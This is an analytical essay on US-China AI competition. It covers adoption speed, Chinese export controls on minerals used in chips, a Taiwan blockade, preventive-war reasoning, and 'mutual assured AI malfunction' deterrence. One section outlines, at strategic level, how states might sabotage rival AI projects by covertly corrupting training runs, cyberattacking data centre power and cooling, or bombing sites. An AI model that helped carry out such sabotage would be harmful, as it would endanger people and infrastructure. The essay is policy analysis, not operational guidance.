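In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to make sure the drugs are safe. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

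A small lead in AI would be worth very little if approvals, training and reorganisation kept the economy's doubling time at ten years. A six-month head start would then make an economy only 3.5% larger.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their group's tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Redesigning a factory or a supply chain is closer to an open-ended task. But these tests measure only current agents, and Binder agrees that current systems are not close to AGI.

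Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. If one country banned robots, another would allow them and become far richer. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error".

That is a fair answer to whether the explosion would happen, but not to who would win it. A few years is far longer than any current lead in models. As with armed forces, slower adoption can cancel a lead in models. If American companies took a year longer than Chinese ones to adopt new models, a six-month American lead would become a six-month Chinese lead in production. Kapoor and colleagues also think governments can change such obstacles. In medicine, for example, they want to know how to make drug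 trials faster. A country that reformed its institutions first could gain more time than one that bought more chips.

The physical economy has not yet begun to speed up in the way Binder describes. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar, and China's electricity use would take 14 years to double at its 2025 growth rate. These figures do not contradict Binder, whose forecast starts only when AI can replace human workers. If robot production and power supply still take many years to double after AGI arrives, the institutional view will look much stronger.

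## How China can press back: minerals, Taiwan and sabotage

China can reduce the value of the American lead without matching American AI, by making the lead harder to keep. It already withholds minerals that chipmakers need. It could also blockade Taiwan or attack data centres, but either step could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Minerals in chips and data centres

The AI industry uses small amounts of many materials that come mostly from China. Some are rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. In the table below, the yttrium figure comes from *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026) and the germanium figure from *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026). The magnet figures are from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The tungsten and silicon figures are US government estimates given in *As Trump meets Xi, China still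 holds the upper hand* (Trapnell, 2026).

| Material | Use | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | coatings inside the machines that etch chips | about 99% of capacity to separate heavy rare earths |
| Germanium | lenses for lasers that cut wafers and drill holes | 69% of supply |
| Tungsten | a gas that forms tiny connections inside chips | about 70% of production capacity |
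| Neodymium, dysprosium and other magnet metals | magnets in hard drives, cooling fans and robots | 91% of refining, 94% of magnets |
| Silicon metal | raw material for wafers | about 80% of production capacity |

Japan has felt the shortages most. In January 2026 Beijing banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, after Tokyo suggested it might use force if China attacked Taiwan. In the first nine months of the year, China sold Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, down from 887 tonnes in the same period a year earlier. In November the oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe, 125 times the Chinese price.

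The chip industry could afford even that price. At $1.15 million a tonne, Japan's 887 tonnes would have cost about $1 billion, less than 0.2% of what the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026. The danger is that there may be none to buy. Etching machines carve chips with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away the machine itself. Without a yttrium coating, the machine's parts shed particles that ruin chips.

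권 reports that Japanese makers of germanium lenses had about a year's stock in January and almost none by December. South Korean companies that build lasers for chip factories now wait three to four years for lenses that used to take a year at most. ASML's EUV machines use the same type of laser to make their light, but ASML buys its lasers from the German company Trumpf, so the Japanese shortage may not affect it. Tungsten is also scarce. Ma (2026) reports in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* that in June two Japanese producers of the tungsten gas were planning to stop production, and that its price had tripled in a year.

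So far there is no sign that these shortages have reduced AI chip output. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia told reporters in the autumn that its production was unaffected. But large manufacturers keep stocks, so a shortage can take a year or more to reach them.

### China's licensing rules and the truce

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or closed plants. Exports recovered once China granted licences.

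In October Beijing went much further. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made magnets, coating materials and parts if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A $50,000 component with $50 of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would need a licence. Beijing would review exports case by case if they were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that these thresholds are almost identical to those in the American controls on China.

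The foreign-made goods rule was due to start on December 1, 2025. But after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October measures, including this rule, for a year, along with a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington cut some tariffs and postponed a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. China had therefore used minerals to get an American export control lifted, at least for a time.

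The truce did not cover the April licence requirements, which are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing also kept its ban on sales to the American military. 王 cites a Reuters report that one large American company with civilian and military customers was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month in 2026 because it could not get licences.

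In November 2026 Beijing extended both suspensions by only two months. The October rare-earth rules are suspended until January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27 (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

Beijing announced the second extension five days after the American rule on renting chips took effect. Its hold over minerals didn't stop Washington from tightening chip controls, and Beijing chose not to retaliate immediately. But from February 17, data centres will need a licence to serve Chinese customers. Both suspensions end before then, so Beijing can still threaten to cut off minerals if Washington enforces the rule.

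### How long it takes to replace Chinese minerals

Chinese mineral controls encourage other countries to build mines and refineries, just as American export controls encourage China to make its own chips. But mines take years to develop. America's mining lobby, which wants faster permits, says the US average is 29 years. A US Geological Survey official told Trapnell that most of the production capacity expected for 2030 "was set in motion before 2025".

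Refining and magnet-making are harder to replace than mining. The IEA compared the 2035 demand for magnet rare earths outside China with what existing plants outside China will produce by then, including their planned expansions.

| Stage | Share of 2035 demand covered | Further expansion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 50% | 2 times |
| Refining | about 25% | 4 times |
| Magnets | well below 20% | 6 times |

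A new refinery outside China costs between 20% and over 150% more to build than one in China, and about 50% more to run. Some of the equipment is nearly as hard to find as the minerals. Only one company outside China sells the machines for an important step in making strong magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

Reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths can be slow, as Japan's experience shows. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japanese companies redesigned products, and the country cut its total demand for rare earths by 30%. The Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with Lynas, an Australian mining company, in 2011, but did not receive its first dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's Malaysian plant until October 2025. Lynas plans to produce yttrium there in 2028.

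The United States has moved faster to build its own rare earth supply since 2025, with large government investments. It has more than tripled its output of the two most common rare earths but still meets only 42% of its demand, according to Gulf Times' *China’s rare earths dominance overshadows Trump’s talks with Xi* (2026). It refines hardly any heavy rare earths. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in November.

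China's leverage shrinks with use, but this takes a decade or so. In the short run, its leverage has grown. In spring 2026, dysprosium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA. By November, it cost about 20 times as much outside China as inside.

China can also slow its competitors down by relaxing the controls. Suppose a new refinery can produce yttrium oxide for $30,000 a tonne. It is very profitable while Europeans pay $1.15 million, but goes bankrupt if China lets them buy at the Chinese price of about $9,000. Investors know this, so they may not fund refineries unless governments guarantee a minimum price.

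Governments could afford such guarantees. The IEA estimates that other countries need to invest about $60 billion over ten years to meet their own demand for magnet rare earths. Full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk. Actual losses would probably be much smaller, since Beijing would grant some licences and companies would find substitutes, but even a loss of 1% would exceed the entire ten-year investment. A stockpile that could replace a year of imports would cost about $200 million a year and could supply factories for part of the time it takes to build new plants.

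### What a blockade of Taiwan would do

Taiwan matters more to American compute than any mineral, because most of TSMC's factories are there. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging a factory. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, its main source of electricity. TSMC also needs imported chemicals, memory and spare parts.

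American companies would keep the chips they already had. But if their compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, a year without new chips would leave them with 40% of what they had expected. China's lag would shrink, since SMIC makes Huawei's processor dies on the mainland. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China had about 2 million. If China added 1.1 million in a year while the United States added none, the ratio would fall from about 7 to 1 to less than 5 to 1. China might add less than that, because it would probably lose foreign memory, parts for its Dutch lithography machines and access to rented chips.

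The damage to the rest of the economy would be worse for China. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 how much output each economy would lose in the first year.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.2% | 40% |
| China | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| United States | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| World | 5% | 10.2% |

The estimate predates most of the AI boom, so it probably understates the American loss. Investment in data centres now supports much of the American stock market, and a year without new chips would stop a large part of that investment.

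### Whether cutting China off makes it less cautious

One argument against export controls is that they remove a reason for China to leave Taiwan alone. If Chinese companies relied on chips from TSMC, a blockade of Taiwan would cut off their supply. China has less to lose from a blockade if the US has already cut off that supply.

But losing AI chips would be a small part of the total cost. A fall of 8.9% in an economy of roughly $20 trillion is about $1.8 trillion, and the almost $18 billion that China spent on Nvidia's H20 chips is about 1% of that. The chips were worth more to China than their price, but even ten times that amount would be only a tenth of the loss. China would also lose much of its trade with the West and the many other chips its companies still buy from Taiwan for phones and cars. Beijing also claimed Taiwan long before AI chips became important.

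Controls could have a bigger effect by widening the gap in compute. If China's leaders believed that AI would decide which country dominates the world, they could see TSMC's factories as the source of an American advantage that they could stop even if they could not match it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. This danger depends much more on how much power China's leaders expect AI to bring than on how many chips China buys.

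### The theory of preventive war

A country may start a war because it expects to be weaker later. Its rising rival could promise not to exploit its future strength, and might even mean it, but nobody could enforce that promise once the rival had become much stronger. The declining country might therefore prefer to fight now, even though both would do better under an enforceable deal. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, set out this logic in a 1995 article.

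A rough version of the calculation is that an attack makes sense if

s × L > r × W

where L is what the declining country expects to lose by waiting, s is the chance that an attack would prevent this loss, W is the harm that a major war would do and r is the chance that the attack leads to one.

Suppose that everything China and the United States are competing over is worth 100 to China, and that China now expects to get 40 of it. A nuclear war would mean a loss of 200, and attacking American data centres would carry a 10% chance of one, so the expected loss from war is 20. If an ordinary American lead would reduce China's share to 35, China would lose only 5 by waiting, so it would have no reason to attack. If superintelligence would reduce its share to 5, it would lose 35 by waiting. An attack with an 80% chance of success would then be worth 28, which is more than the expected loss of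 20, but an attack with a 40% chance would be worth only 14. These invented numbers illustrate why both the size of the American lead and the chance of destroying it matter.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might not eliminate the other side's programme. A government also seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless, though the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if one country's AI were obviously improving itself very quickly.

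If China is only a few months behind, it has little reason to start a preventive war, because it can expect to catch up. The danger of war would be greater if China believed it was about to fall behind for good. Limits on AI development that each side could verify would reduce this danger more than promises about how the winner would behave, because the limits would prevent the shift in power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

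*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could deter any country from trying to use AI to dominate the others, because each would expect its rivals to attack such a project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

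A rival would start by spying on an AI project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the site. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear what would trigger each step, and that data centres be built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that this would work like nuclear deterrence. A government can't miss a nuclear attack, and it can retaliate afterwards with weapons that survived. But it would have to stop a bid for AI dominance before the bid succeeded, without being sure how close the project was. Attacking early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, while waiting for proof might leave it too late to act.

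Sabotage might also cause only a short delay. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, destroying half of a country's chips sets it back about seven months. A rival with one-seventh of a country's compute would have to destroy 86% of that country's chips, which are spread over many sites, to draw level. The rival could focus on the leading lab, but the government could then give that lab chips from cloud companies and social networks. Corrupting the software without being noticed might cause a longer delay, but a spy with that much access could steal the model instead, which would both shrink the lead and help the spy's own country.

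The threat of sabotage can deter even if an attack might fail. Data centres that use as much power as a city are hard to hide, and AI companies have weaker security than missile bases. A government that thought it had a one-in-three chance of losing a $35 billion site might prefer to negotiate. Ideally the threat would lead to an agreement, but it is most dangerous if each side privately expects its own defences to hold.

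### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China's response to a widening American lead would depend on how much its leaders value superintelligence. As Chan told Congress, Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building it. Beijing has a programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make China self-sufficient in chips. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly describes Washington as betting on the best models and Beijing on widespread use of AI.

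Chinese companies' lower spending on AI fits this description, but it is weak evidence of what they want, because they also have less money and can't buy the best chips.

Beijing's decisions are better evidence of what it expects from AI. In 2026 it let in far fewer American H200 chips than Washington was willing to license. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the competition within two or three years would hardly have refused them. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers than about getting the chips, which makes sense if it expects the competition to last decades.

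China's use of minerals suggests the same. It restricted exports in disputes over tariffs, American blacklists and Japan's position on Taiwan, then traded some of the restrictions for concessions. Its public conditions have not included an end to American work on superintelligence.

None of this rules out a secret project, and China's aims could change quickly. Its chip programme would serve a race for superintelligence just as well as it serves industry. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear intent on racing, and warn that an American attempt to reach superintelligence first could provoke it to start. For now, China is more likely to answer new controls with mineral restrictions than with an attack on Taiwan or data centres. An obvious American breakthrough would change that, because Beijing would have to decide within months whether it could accept the result.
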